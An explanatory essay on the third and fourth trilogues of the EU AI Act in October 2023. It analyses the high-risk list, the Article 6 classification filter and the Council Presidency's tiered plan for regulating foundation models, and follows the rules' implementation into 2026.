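# The third and fourth trilogues on the EU AI Act, October 2023

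## The state of the negotiations and the third trilogue, 2–3 October 2023

The Artificial Intelligence Act, the European Union's general law on AI, became law in 2024. In October 2023 it was still a draft, with three differing versions. All three took a risk-based approach, in which a company's duties grow with the danger of the system it sells. They banned a few practices and set transparency rules for systems that interact with people or generate images. Much of the rest dealt with high-risk AI systems, which CDT (the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group) describes as those that pose significant risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. A company may sell such a system in the EU only if the system meets requirements on matters such as risk management, data and human oversight, and only after a conformity assessment. Some systems are high-risk because they are part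 of a product that EU safety law already covers, and others because they have a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring or border control.

The European Commission proposes EU laws. To pass them, the European Parliament, elected by citizens, and the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, must both adopt the same text. When their versions differ, they negotiate in a trilogue, a closed meeting of Parliament, Council and Commission. Any agreement they reach there is provisional until Parliament and Council adopt it. Between trilogues, officials and advisers do most of the drafting in technical meetings and leave the points they cannot settle to the politicians.

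Because the meetings are closed, accounts of them depend on leaks, interviews and the negotiators' own papers. Reuters' *EU lawmakers make progress in crucial talks on new AI rules* (2023), for instance, is based on five unnamed sources. The fullest record is a series of notes in which the Council's chair briefed the member states before each round. The notes are marked LIMITE, which restricts them to internal circulation, and they give the Council's side.

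Spain chaired the Council from July to December 2023, holding the Presidency that passes to a different member state every six months. Carme Artigas, its secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, was the Council's chair on the file, as Eunews (2023) reported. Coreper, the committee of the member states' ambassadors in Brussels, sets the limits of the Council's mandate, and the Presidency had to ask it for a revised mandate each time it wanted to move closer to Parliament's position. Parliament's two lead negotiators, or co-rapporteurs, were Brando Benifei of Italy's Democratic Party, for the internal market committee, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian member of the liberal Renew Europe group, for the civil liberties committee. The Commission took part as the author of the original proposal.

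### How the text got to October

The Commission published that proposal on 21 April 2021. The Council adopted its position unanimously on 6 December 2022. Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, with 771 amendments according to Arnold & Porter's *European Parliament adopts its version of AI Act* (2023). The first trilogue took place the same day, while Sweden still held the Council presidency. It was mostly ceremonial. Each institution set out its priorities, and the negotiators gave their technical teams a broad mandate to work on the whole text.

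The second trilogue, on 18 July, was the first under Spain's Council presidency. The Presidency had prepared for it in a note of 10 July, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The later notes have the same title, so they can only be told apart by date. Much of the agenda was uncontroversial, including the obligations of providers, the bodies that certify products, and technical standards. The measures on innovation were more contested. Parliament wanted to require every member state to set up at least one regulatory sandbox, a supervised environment in which companies can develop and test AI, while the Council wanted to leave this optional. The Presidency asked the ambassadors whether they could accept a compulsory sandbox if states were allowed to share one.

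The negotiators found a compromise on most of the innovation chapter in July. They left open whether companies could test high-risk systems in real-world conditions outside a sandbox, which the Council's text allowed and Parliament's did not. They also did not settle whether organisations must assess the effects on fundamental rights before using high-risk systems, a duty Parliament had added.

Spain wanted a deal by the end of the year, when its Council presidency ended. It had told the other governments in May, in the Council of the European Union's *Work programme of the incoming Presidency* (2023), that AI would be one of its main objectives. The elections of 6–9 June 2024 set a deadline for everyone else too. Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2023) estimated that a political agreement was needed by mid-February at the latest, because the last plenary session before the elections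 was in April. Part of the time in between was for the lawyer-linguists, who check a law's wording in every official language. Tudorache thought they might need two months, according to his interview with Fleming-Jones (2023) in *EU AI Act nearing agreement despite three key roadblocks*. Even after the October meetings, Kai Zenner, a parliamentary adviser, put the chance of finishing before the elections at only 50-50, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act negotiations face tight timeline ahead of EU elections*.

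### The agenda for Strasbourg

Ten technical meetings followed the July trilogue. On 25 September 2023, the Council Presidency sent Coreper the results in a 265-page note. Nearly all of the note is a table that sets the Commission's proposal, Parliament's version and the Council's version side by side, with a draft agreement in the last column.

The negotiators in Strasbourg first had to confirm what the technical teams had already agreed. This covered Articles 8–12, which open the chapter of requirements for high-risk systems and deal with risk management, data, documentation and record-keeping. It also covered registration, the sandboxes, market surveillance (national authorities' checks on products already on sale), fines and the final provisions.

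Each row in the table was coloured to show its status. Green meant that the technical teams had provisionally agreed the wording. Yellow meant the same, subject to final checks by Parliament. Red meant that the row had to wait for a political decision on a larger issue, such as the prohibitions, police use of AI or foundation models (models able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks). Square brackets marked single phrases within a row that had to wait for such a decision.

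Article 8(2) is a typical green row. Parliament had wanted foreseeable misuse to be considered when judging whether a system meets the requirements, but the agreed text leaves that out. A yellow row could still contain a real disagreement, as the one on risk analysis in Article 9 did. Both sides accepted that a provider must identify the reasonably foreseeable risks of its system, but the list of things at risk was still in brackets. Parliament's version added democracy, the rule of law and the environment to health, safety and fundamental rights.

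The Presidency also hoped to close three political topics in Strasbourg: the contents of Annex III, the subject matter and scope of the Act, and classification, meaning the test by which a provider could show that a system with an Annex III use was not high-risk.

### The list of high-risk uses

On Annex III the Presidency asked the member states for one explicit concession, which was to drop two exemptions for small firms.

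The first exemption concerned credit scoring. The Commission had proposed to exempt small providers that built a scoring system for their own use, and the Council had kept the exemption for micro and small enterprises, which the EU defines as firms with fewer than 50 employees and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. Parliament had replaced it with an exemption for systems that detect financial fraud, and the draft agreement followed Parliament. The second exemption concerned AI that assesses risk and sets prices in life and health insurance. The Council had added this use to the list, again with an exemption for small firms. The draft kept the use on the list but removed the exemption.

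The Presidency argued that the harm to a person's fundamental rights in these two cases does not depend on the size of the company. That seems right, since an applicant whom a faulty model turns down for a loan is harmed just as much when the lender is small. The case for the exemptions therefore has to rest on cost, because a small lender must spread the same compliance work over fewer customers, and on the limit to a firm's own use, which keeps a faulty system from spreading to other lenders.

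According to the Presidency, deleting these exemptions was the compromise's only departure from the Council's mandate on the list. The table appears to contradict this. Its green rows include several uses from Parliament's version that the Council's lacked, among them software that monitors for cheating in exams and systems meant to influence how people vote. The draft also accepted Parliament's addition of emergency calls and patient triage. Perhaps the Presidency considered these changes too minor to need a fresh mandate, though a provider of exam software would probably not have considered them minor.

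The red rows covered the more contentious uses, including biometric identification, lie detectors, crime prediction, and border surveillance. These all depended on the negotiators' decisions on prohibitions and law enforcement, so nobody expected to settle them in Strasbourg. Parliament's proposal to list the recommender systems of very large social media platforms was also red.

### Scope: national security and open source

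The institutions disagreed about what the Act should exclude from its scope. The Commission had excluded only AI for exclusively military purposes, and Parliament had not amended that wording. The Council's text excluded any activity outside the scope of EU law and "in any event" all military, defence and national security activities, whatever type of entity carried them out. It would therefore have exempted private contractors working on national security as well as intelligence services.

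The Presidency's compromise kept national security in the exclusion but removed the words "in any event". It also limited the exclusion to entities that a member state had entrusted with such tasks. The Presidency's note called this "a minor alignment" with the Data Act, another EU law on which the institutions had just agreed. The change would still have required a company to prove that a government had given it the task, and governments guard national security closely because the EU treaties leave it to them. The row was marked red, and the dispute continued into the final round.

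Parliament also wanted to exempt AI components released under free and open-source licences. Neither the Commission nor the Council had such a clause. The exemption would not apply if a provider put the component into a system that was high-risk, prohibited or subject to the transparency rules. Parliament also excluded foundation models from the exemption, but the Presidency left that sentence in brackets because the institutions had not yet agreed how to regulate such models. The Presidency asked the member states whether they could accept the exemption on the understanding that high-risk systems stayed covered.

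Other parts of the scope were nearer to agreement. The Presidency proposed to accept references to democracy and the rule of law in the opening article, and to replace Parliament's "the environment" with "sustainability". The Council's exemption for scientific research remained, on condition that the research respects fundamental rights. There was less progress on Parliament's proposal to apply the Act to European companies that sell prohibited systems outside the EU. The draft column has no text for it, only a remark that the point needs careful discussion because it resembles export control.

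### What the negotiators agreed

Agence Europe's *AI Act*, an article in the news agency's daily bulletin, reported that the negotiators had approved the requirements for high-risk systems. The Presidency gave a less positive account in the Council of the European Union's note of 17 October 2023. It wrote that the meeting had endorsed further "less controversial parts" of the proposal, but that talks on all three political topics "proved inconclusive and no agreements were reached". It repeated this word for word in the Council's note of 24 November 2023.

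Both accounts can be true, because they concern different provisions. The requirements, which begin at Article 8, set out what the provider of a high-risk system must do, while Article 6 determines which systems are high-risk. After Strasbourg, a company that sold software for sorting job applications could read a nearly finished text on risk management and record-keeping but could not yet tell whether any of it would apply to its product.

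Even so, the agency's headline was somewhat too broad. The Presidency's November list of provisionally agreed articles omits Articles 13 to 15, the last three in the chapter of requirements. One of these, Article 14 on human oversight, was linked to the exceptions for the police. In *More and more technical meetings to try to make progress*, a follow-up in the same bulletin, Mangin wrote more cautiously of compromises on "certain requirements". He added that the negotiators had not yet started on the definitions and the recitals (the explanatory preamble), and still had to settle when authorities could see a system's source code.

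One of Parliament's rapporteurs gave a more optimistic account, reported by Osborne Clarke, in which sandboxes, market surveillance, fines and the requirements were all agreed. The law firm added that the "architecture" for classification was also settled. That is defensible if it means only the basic structure, since Tudorache told Fleming-Jones on 23 October that Parliament and Council both accepted that some Annex III systems should be exempt from the high-risk rules, and that technical teams were considering several ways to do it. The claim that fines were agreed goes too far, because Tudorache said in the same interview that their level was still open, and the Presidency still listed fines as unsettled in late November. Where the accounts conflict, the Presidency's is safer to rely on, because the Presidency had to tell the ambassadors exactly which points still needed their consent.

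### The three weeks before the next trilogue

The negotiators planned seven technical meetings before the next trilogue, the first on 6 October, according to Mangin. The head of the office of Axel Voss, a German conservative MEP, warned on X that there was "no reason to rush into a political agreement" before the technical details were clear.

By 17 October four of the meetings had taken place, and the Presidency had consulted the member states on its plans for 24 October. The negotiators were to return to classification and the Annex III list, now without the biometric and police uses. For both topics the Council of the European Union intended to rely on the mandate Coreper had given it on 29 September, before the Strasbourg trilogue. That mandate was based on the September compromise, which deleted the small-firm exemptions, so those exemptions had probably not blocked agreement on the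 list.

The agenda no longer covered scope as a whole. The Presidency moved national security into a package with the prohibitions and law enforcement, and listed real-world testing among the topics ready for agreement. It offered Parliament several safeguards on testing. The Council's original text allowed a company to start a test if the national authority did not object within 30 days, and to run it for up to a year. The new proposal required the authority's approval, although 45 days without a reply would count as approval, and limited tests to six months, extendable once by another six. It also allowed participants to have their data deleted and inspectors to make unannounced visits.

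The Presidency had no legal text to offer on foundation models or the package on prohibitions. It planned to take only "landing zones", its term for outlines of possible compromises, to Brussels and to have the text drafted afterwards, in time for a further trilogue on 6 December.

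## The Article 6 filter, from the September draft to the agreement of 24 October

Classification was one of the topics on which the Strasbourg talks had failed. On 24 October in Brussels, the negotiators discussed it along with foundation models and the prohibitions, and the Presidency later reported agreement only on classification. The deal set out how a system with an Annex III use can avoid being classified as high-risk. This exemption, which came to be known as the filter, is Article 6(2a) in the agreed text and Article 6(3) in the adopted Act.

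A company whose system passes the Article 6 filter is exempt from all the high-risk requirements. Otherwise it must meet all of them, because the rules have no lighter version for borderline cases.

### Three starting positions

The Commission's proposal classified any system with a use listed in Annex III as high-risk, with no filter. That rule was simple to apply, but it treated a program that translated application letters for a recruiter much like one that scored the applicants.

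The Council kept this default and added an exemption for systems whose output was "purely accessory" to the decision and therefore unlikely to lead to a significant risk. In the preamble, it gave translation for information and document management as examples, and said that profiling, the automated evaluation of a person from their data, should not typically count as accessory. The Commission was to set out the details in implementing acts within a year of the Act's entry into force. A committee of national representatives votes on these secondary rules, so the governments would have kept some control over how wide the exemption became.

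Parliament's version changed the definition itself, so that a system with a listed use was high-risk only if it posed a "significant risk" of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights or, in the case of critical infrastructure, to the environment. The provider had to consider how severe, intense, probable and lasting the harm might be, and whether it would affect one person or a group.

A provider that found no significant risk had to send a reasoned notification to the national authority, or to the AI Office, then only a proposed supervisory body, if it planned to sell in more than one member state. A one-page summary could be enough. The authority had three months to object. The provider could start selling without waiting for an answer, but it risked a fine if it had misclassified the system and launched it before the three months were over.

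The Council's test is the easier of the two for a company to apply. A developer usually knows whether its software's output feeds into a decision, but estimating the probability that a product will harm someone's fundamental rights is much harder, particularly before anyone has used it.

### From three conditions to four

The Presidency's compromise replaced both tests with a short list of tasks. According to the Council of the European Union's note of 25 September, Annex III systems would be high-risk by default, but a provider could exempt its system by showing that it met one of three conditions. The note listed one remaining difference with Parliament, which wanted looser conditions to give providers more freedom in classifying their systems. This is a little surprising, since Parliament was stricter on most questions of fundamental rights. The Presidency asked the member states for flexibility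 to concede this point.

The agreed version has four conditions. It appears in the Council of the European Union's note of 24 November, a month after the trilogue, so the technical teams may have edited it in the meantime. They probably changed little of substance, since Morgan Lewis' *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023) reported on 26 October that the institutions had agreed on wording for Article 6.

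| | Draft of 25 September | Agreed text |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural tasks | A narrow procedural task "of low complexity" | A narrow procedural task |
| Support for human work | Confirming or improving an accessory factor of a human assessment, without replacing the assessment | Improving the result of a human activity that is already complete |
| Decision patterns | No such condition | Detecting patterns in decisions, or departures from earlier patterns, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless there is proper human review |
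| Preparation | A preparatory task for an assessment relevant to an Annex III use | The same |
| Profiling of people | Always high-risk | Always high-risk |
| Location of the conditions | Annex III | Article 6 |

In both versions, meeting one condition is enough. Removing "of low complexity" widened the first condition. The phrase was also ambiguous, because a simple task can require complicated software.

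The second condition changed from a test of importance to a test of timing. In the September draft, the tool could affect only an accessory part of the assessment. Under the agreed text, it may improve any part of the work once a person has finished it. Most providers would gain from this, but the condition no longer covers a tool that assists a person who is still deciding.

The third condition is new. The adopted Act's preamble gives the example of software that checks, after grading, whether a teacher has departed from their usual pattern. The condition's awkward wording, read literally, lets such a system influence or even replace the human assessment as long as someone properly reviews the result. A tired reviewer may simply accept what the software suggests.

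The agreed text opens with a general statement that an Annex III system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". This combines Parliament's test of significant risk with a reworded version of the Council's idea of an accessory output. The text then says "this shall be the case" if the system meets one or more of four criteria. The natural reading is that a provider whose system meets a criterion does not have to prove separately that the system is safe. It is less clear whether a harmless system that meets none of the criteria could also be exempt. It probably could not, since the Commission received a power to add criteria for harmless systems, which would have little use if those systems were already exempt.

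The September draft made significant risk part of the definition of a high-risk system. The agreed text returned to the Commission's rule that all Annex III systems are high-risk and made the filter a derogation from it. EU courts generally interpret exceptions narrowly, so this change could put a provider at a disadvantage in a doubtful case.

### Three recruitment tools

Suppose a firm sells three tools to recruiters. The first reads CVs and copies their contents into fields such as name, degree and previous employer. The second corrects the grammar and tone of notes a recruiter has written after an interview. The third ranks the candidates for a job. If all three count as recruitment systems under Annex III, the Commission's original proposal would have made them high-risk.

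The first tool would probably have passed the filter in September. The draft preamble's example of a narrow procedural task of low complexity was classifying and labelling files, and filling in fields is much the same. But an inspector could have objected that software able to read any CV, in any layout or language, is not of low complexity. The agreed text removes that objection, but it would not protect the firm if the firm later added a field for "estimated potential", because the tool would then be evaluating the candidate.

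The second tool fits the September draft badly. A recruiter's notes contain the assessment itself, so the firm would have had to argue that the wording of the notes is only an accessory factor. The case is easy under the agreed text, since the recruiter has finished writing and the tool improves the result. It would be harder if the tool changed "hesitant but capable" to "weak", because the edit could affect who gets the job.

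The third tool is high-risk under both texts because it profiles people. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work. Without the profiling rule, the firm could plausibly have argued that a ranking only prepares the recruiter's own assessment. A seller can describe almost any software as preparation for a human decision, so the profiling rule is the main limit on the last condition.

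Product names are not much help in telling these tools apart. The Commission's web page on the law, *AI Act* (2026), lists "CV-sorting software for recruitment" among the high-risk uses. A firm could market either the first or the third tool under that name, although the first sorts the information within each CV and the third sorts the applicants.

### Self-assessment and the safeguards around it

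Under both drafts, the provider decided whether its own system qualified for the exemption from high-risk classification. The September draft had already dropped Parliament's requirement that providers notify an authority, which would then have three months to object. Instead, the provider had to write down its assessment before putting the system on the market and hand it over if an authority asked.

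The provider also had to register the system in an EU database, even though it had concluded that the system was not high-risk. Under the September draft, the entry had to state which condition the provider relied on and briefly summarise its reasons. One sentence was still in brackets, leaving open whether this duty would cover systems for critical infrastructure, biometrics, the police and border control.

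The September draft gave the national market surveillance authorities the job of catching mistakes. They could carry out checks, using the database to choose which systems to examine. If an authority had sufficient reason to think that a system was high-risk after all, it had to evaluate the system. If the evaluation confirmed this, the authority had to order the provider to comply within a set period. It also had to inform the Commission and the other member states if the system was used outside its own country.

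A provider could be fined if it failed to comply in time or had misclassified the system in order to circumvent the requirements. A company that made an honest mistake and corrected it promptly would therefore pay nothing, which is milder than Parliament's version. The authority would also have to establish why the provider had classified the system as it did, which is difficult when the conditions are vague enough to support several readings. Article 80 of the adopted Act keeps this procedure, including the reference to circumvention.

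As two further safeguards, the agreed text requires the Commission to issue guidelines on the conditions and lets it change those conditions by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that either Parliament or the Council can block. The guidelines must include "a comprehensive list of practical examples" of systems that are high-risk and systems that are not, a requirement added since the September draft.

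In the September draft, the Commission's power to update the conditions had no special limits. The agreed text added limits that favour protection. The Commission may add or modify a criterion only if there is "concrete and reliable evidence" of Annex III systems that pose no significant risk. It must delete a criterion if there is such evidence that deletion is necessary to maintain the level of protection. No change may reduce the overall level of protection in the EU. These rules depend on someone collecting the evidence, and the registration entries are an obvious first source.

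### Objections to the filter

On 7 September, before the Presidency sent out its draft, more than 115 civil society organisations had called for the whole mechanism to be removed. Their appeal appears in EDRi's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole and protect human rights* (2023). AlgorithmWatch's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act* (2023) gives the number of organisations as 118. The organisations blamed lobbying by large technology companies for the changes to Article 6 and asked the legislators to restore the Commission's text.

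Their main argument was that a company that profits from selling a system has a reason to understate its risks, and the filter would let that company decide whether the law's substantive rules apply to it. Access Now's version of the statement, *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act*, added that companies would not know which systems were high-risk and that the single market would fragment.

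The argument about incentives is strong, and the compromise made it somewhat stronger. The signatories were criticizing the earlier Council and Parliament versions, but under Parliament's version an authority would at least have received notice of every exemption. Under the agreed text, the authority has to look for exemptions itself. Registration helps only with companies that register, and not with those that stay silent or convince themselves that their product has no Annex III use.

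Under the Commission's proposal, too, a provider would have had to judge for itself whether its software was "for recruitment", so going back to the original text would have reduced self-classification without ending it. It would also have put the translation program under the same requirements as the ranking tool, which is the argument for having a filter. The reason to let companies apply the filter themselves is more practical, since reviewing every exempt product in advance would need a large staff in each member state.

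The four criteria partly address the concern about legal certainty. "A preparatory task" is vague, but a provider and an inspector can argue about whether the term applies by looking at what the software does, which is harder with "significant risk" alone. There is still a danger that authorities in 27 countries will apply the criteria differently, and the guidelines are the main means of keeping their decisions consistent.

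Parliament's own lawyers were also critical. Its Legal Service wrote a paper on Articles 6 and 7 and Annex III, dated 13 October, which the press described as a legal opinion against the filter. In *The EU Parliament’s legal office opinion on high-risk classification ‘filters’*, Schmalenberger (2023) describes asking Parliament for a copy under the EU's rules on access to documents. Parliament answered that the Legal Service had "not established a formal legal opinion on the matter". The paper was an informal "non-paper", which Parliament then published in its register. It was advice to the negotiators and carries less weight than a legal position formally adopted by Parliament.

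The lead MEPs kept the filter anyway. Before the trilogue they circulated a revised draft, which Digital Watch's *EU’s AI Act* summarised. It exempted systems that have minimal influence on decisions, improve human work, detect decision patterns or do preparatory work. Profiling stayed high-risk. Market surveillance authorities could evaluate a system and fine a provider for misclassifying it, and the Commission could adjust the criteria under certain circumstances.

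Judging by that summary, the agreement of 24 October stayed close to the MEPs' draft. Parliament obtained the more flexible conditions it had wanted since September, including the new one on decision patterns. It responded to the critics by strengthening control after a product reaches the market, which leaves the conflict of interest in place but is meant to deter abuse of it. The conditions also moved from the annex into Article 6 around this time. That may have been a response to the Legal Service, whose paper dealt with these provisions, but the Presidency gives no reason for the move in its covering note.

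### The filter since 2023

Article 6(3) of the adopted Act keeps the four conditions and the profiling rule, with only small changes in wording. The duties to document and register are in Article 6(4). The preamble settles the case of the second recruitment tool fairly clearly, since it mentions systems that improve the language of documents people have already drafted.

The Act gave the European Commission until 2 February 2026 to issue the guidelines, but it missed that date. It published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May and took comments until 23 June. The draft covers only whether a system is high-risk, and guidance on how to comply is to follow separately, according to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026).

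The negotiators had asked for a comprehensive list of examples. Osborne Clarke described the list in the draft as non-exhaustive, with updates to come. That is sensible for a fast-moving market, though it leaves more to the judgement of companies and inspectors. CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance* reported that CDT Europe objected to several of the examples because they could lead to inconsistent application of the Act. The civil society groups had voiced a similar fear of fragmentation in 2023.

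The Commission later tried to remove one of the October safeguards, the registration of systems exempted by the filter, in its proposal for the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the AI Act. In answers to member states published by the Council of the EU, the Commission called this "proportionate and balanced" because it would reduce compliance costs while strong safeguards remained. Companies would have saved little, since they would still have had to write the assessment that the registration entry summarises. The authorities would have lost their easiest way of finding out who was using the exemption.

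Parliament and Council did not accept it. The final law, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, adds three paragraphs to Article 6, all about AI in regulated products. It leaves Article 6(3) and 6(4) unchanged, so the duty to register remains.

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for Annex III systems were due to apply. It delayed those rules by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, according to Marcelin's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. It also delayed the rules for AI in regulated products by a year, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

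The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) blames late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities and assessment bodies. The European standards organisations had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Marcelin noted that by October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

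## The tiered plan for foundation models discussed on 24 October

The filter sorts AI systems by purpose, which works for a program that ranks job applicants but not for a foundation model. The same language model can summarise a court ruling, write a phishing email or rank applicants, and its developer may not know which of these its customers will choose. The Presidency had outlined a plan for regulating such models to reconcile two very different mandates, and the negotiators also discussed it on the evening of 24 October.

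### What the two mandates regulated

A foundation model is the trained model itself. A general-purpose AI (GPAI) system is a product that runs on a foundation model, such as the chatbot ChatGPT, which runs on OpenAI's GPT models.

The Council adopted its mandate six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its new rules covered only systems. According to the Council's press release on the mandate (*Council of EU*, 2022), certain requirements for high-risk systems would also apply to general-purpose systems that could become part of a high-risk one. The Commission would first have to set out how in an implementing act, based on a consultation and an impact assessment. Until then, the companies would have no concrete duties under these rules.

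The European Parliament put duties on the developers of foundation models, however their customers used the models. A developer had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, check its training data for bias, and involve independent experts in evaluating the model. It also had to limit energy use, write documentation for the firms that build on the model, run a quality management system and register the model in the EU database. These duties applied equally to a small open-source model and to the largest commercial one. Parliament defined "large training runs", which need very large amounts of computing power, but only asked a new AI Office to set thresholds for them and keep a record.

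Combining the two mandates in full would have applied Parliament's whole list of duties to every foundation model and the high-risk rules to many of the products built on them. Keeping only the Council's rules would have left the makers of those products responsible for faults they could not repair. The Mozilla Foundation's *The AI Act foundation models from gridlock to go ahead* made this point on behalf of smaller firms, which would otherwise have to fix flaws in someone else's model. A tiered plan could merge the mandates by giving every developer a few duties, reserving heavy ones for the developers of the most powerful models, and keeping the Council's rules for high-risk uses.

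### The duties in the plan

The plan is in an annex to the Council of the European Union's note of 17 October. It would have required the developer of any foundation model to document the model and its training before release. The developer would also have had to evaluate the model with standardised benchmarks and record the results of internal red-teaming, in which staff try to make the model misbehave. After release, the developer would have had to inform the firms that build on the model and let them test it. The list is much shorter than Parliament's. It leaves out bias checks, energy use, quality management and registration, and it limits the duty to reduce risks to the developers of "very capable" models and to widely used products.

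The developer of a very capable model would also have had to hire outside red-testers vetted by the AI Office, send the Office their results, and have a system for assessing and reducing risks, including systemic ones such as threats to public health or mass disinformation that damages democracy. After release, independent auditors or researchers would carry out regular audits, which the Presidency described as checks on the transparency obligations. On that wording, an auditor could establish that a developer had documented its tests, but not that it had dealt with the problems they revealed. Developers would set out much of the detail on reducing risks in a voluntary code of conduct, which the Commission would endorse.

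Providers of GPAI systems used "at scale" would have extra duties. A system qualified if it had 10,000 registered business users or 45 million registered end users, though both numbers were still in brackets. Its provider would need outside red-teaming and a risk management system, but could ask for an exemption by showing that the system did not pose the risks that come with wide adoption. The Presidency also considered extending the duties to smaller systems whose risks the developer of the underlying model could not adequately address.

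Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), a lobbying paper on the plan, called for dropping the rules for products at scale. Google argued that a system with few users can do great harm if those users make decisions in critical sectors, while millions may use another for trivial tasks. That is true, but the number of users still matters, since a fault that misleads one user in a thousand misleads 45,000 people when a product has 45 million users. Google's practical objection to outside red-teaming is harder to answer, because qualified testers are scarce and the same few people might see several competitors' confidential work.

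The plan also kept the Council's approach in a rule for all GPAI systems, whatever their size. Each provider would have to state whether customers could use the system for high-risk purposes. A provider that excluded such uses would have to detect and prevent them, and one that allowed them would have to meet the high-risk requirements for each use.

### Which models would count as very capable

The Presidency acknowledged that nobody yet had the tools to predict or measure the capabilities of the most advanced models. It therefore proposed using the amount of computation in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), as a proxy for capability. The threshold would match the most powerful models expected in 2024 and 2025, but the Presidency gave no number. Models already on sale in October 2023 would probably have fallen below it.

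A developer whose model reached the threshold would have to notify the AI Office, and the law would presume that the model was very capable. The developer could rebut the presumption in the same notification. In exceptional cases the Office could also designate a model below the threshold as very capable, notably after an investigation prompted by a warning from scientists. The Presidency suggested also measuring the amount of training data and the number of high-risk applications built on the model. To count the applications, the Office would need the providers of high-risk systems to name the underlying model when they registered.

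Google objected that compute tracks capability only if the architecture, the training algorithm and the data stay the same. Developers keep changing all three, and small models such as Mistral 7B had performed surprisingly well. This is a good reason to update the threshold and to allow designation below it, both of which were in the plan. Google also argued that two models trained with equal compute would not be equally safe if only one had been carefully tested. This objection is weaker, because the threshold was only meant to select the models that need more testing, and both models would get it.

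Google preferred to classify models by their performance in evaluations. In principle this is better than classifying them by the amount of computation used to train them, but Google conceded that such evaluations were not yet well established. It wanted to leave the details to voluntary codes.

European companies disliked the threshold too. In *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), issued on the day of the trilogue, the industry group European AI Forum and three firms, including the German developer Aleph Alpha, denied that FLOPs correlate with capability at all, a stronger claim than Google had made. They proposed dividing models into open and closed ones instead. A developer that published its model, its risk documentation and a guide to responsible use would have only the duties that apply to all models, while closed models would also need outside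 red-teaming and audits. Openness helps researchers find faults, but it does not make a dangerous capability less dangerous, and a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

The definition behind the threshold could give companies grounds to argue that their models should leave the class even though the models had become no safer, a problem neither paper raised. The Presidency described very capable models as ones that "go beyond the current state-of-the-art" and that researchers may not fully understand. Suppose one company releases the best model in the world in January, and a rival releases an equally good one in June. By June the first model is arguably the state of the art. The rival could argue that the presumption is rebutted because its model only matches the first, and the first company could then ask why its own model should stay in the class.

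Parliament's mandate offers a partial solution. It defined the state of the art in terms of "consolidated findings of science, technology and experience", which lag behind the newest products. Under that definition, both models could count as very capable until researchers understood them well. But companies and regulators would argue about when that had happened, and the plan had no rule for removing a model from the class. A simpler test would have been whether a model matches or exceeds the most capable ones available, which would have covered both.

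### Copyright and AI-generated content

Two further sets of duties would apply regardless of a model's capability or number of users. The first concerned copyright. EU law lets developers copy works for text and data mining unless the rights holder opts out. Under the plan, the developer of any foundation model would have to show that it had taken adequate measures to respect copyright law, including these opt-outs. It would also have to publish its copyright policies and a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, following a template from the AI Office.

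Parliament had asked for a summary of only the copyrighted training data. The Presidency's wording covered all training content, which is easier to apply because developers do not have to work out which of billions of web pages are protected. Some governments doubted that the Act needed copyright rules, and according to the law firm DLA Piper, member states considered existing law adequate.

The second set would require providers of systems that generate content to make their output detectable as artificial, using methods that were effective, interoperable and robust as far as technically feasible. The feasibility condition mattered most for text, for which the Presidency acknowledged there was no established technique. Google wanted marking to remain voluntary until the technology had matured.

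### The proposed AI Office

Parliament had wanted the AI Office to be an independent EU body with its own legal personality and a management board of national regulators. The Presidency proposed placing it inside the Commission while presenting it to the public as a "self-standing organisation". This would be cheaper and would let the Office use the Commission's existing experts, but it would make the Office less independent of the Commission's political leadership.

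The Office would enforce the rules for foundation models and for GPAI systems at scale, while national authorities continued to supervise other AI systems. The Office could demand documents, organise audits, investigate after an alert and, as a last resort, suspend a model. Suspension would be simple for a model that customers reach through the developer's servers, because the developer can switch off access. It would achieve much less if other people already had copies of the model's files.

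The Presidency suggested paying for the extra staff with levies on very capable models and on GPAI systems at scale. Morgan Lewis reported that Parliament's negotiators opposed financing the Office with such a fee. The levies would have made the companies that create the work pay for it, but they would also have given the Office a financial interest in classifying more models as very capable.

### A firm with 12,000 business users

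Suppose a firm sells a general-purpose chatbot that other companies connect to their own software. The chatbot has 12,000 registered business users and runs on a very capable model from another company. The plan would have divided the duties as follows.

| Duty | Model developer | Chatbot firm |
|---|---|---|
| Document and evaluate the model | Yes | No |
| Inform firms that build on the model and let them test it | Yes | No |
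| Outside red-teaming | Of the model | Of the chatbot |
| Assess and reduce risks | For the model | For the chatbot |
| Copyright policy and summary of training content | Yes | No |
| Make output detectable as artificial | Only for its own products | Yes |
| State whether high-risk uses are allowed | Only for its own products | Yes |

The two rounds of red-teaming would overlap. Testers of the model look for what it can do, such as giving instructions for a weapon, while testers of the chatbot look for what gets past the firm's filters. If the firm has added little to the model, the second round will mostly repeat the first. The Presidency recognised the problem and wrote that the relation between the two levels needed "further consideration". The plan was also inconsistent about audits, which are missing from its list of duties for products at scale even though the Office's powers include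 compliance checks on those products.

If one of the firm's customers wants to use the chatbot to rank job applicants, the firm must either allow it and meet the high-risk requirements for recruitment, or forbid it and detect and prevent such use among 12,000 customers.

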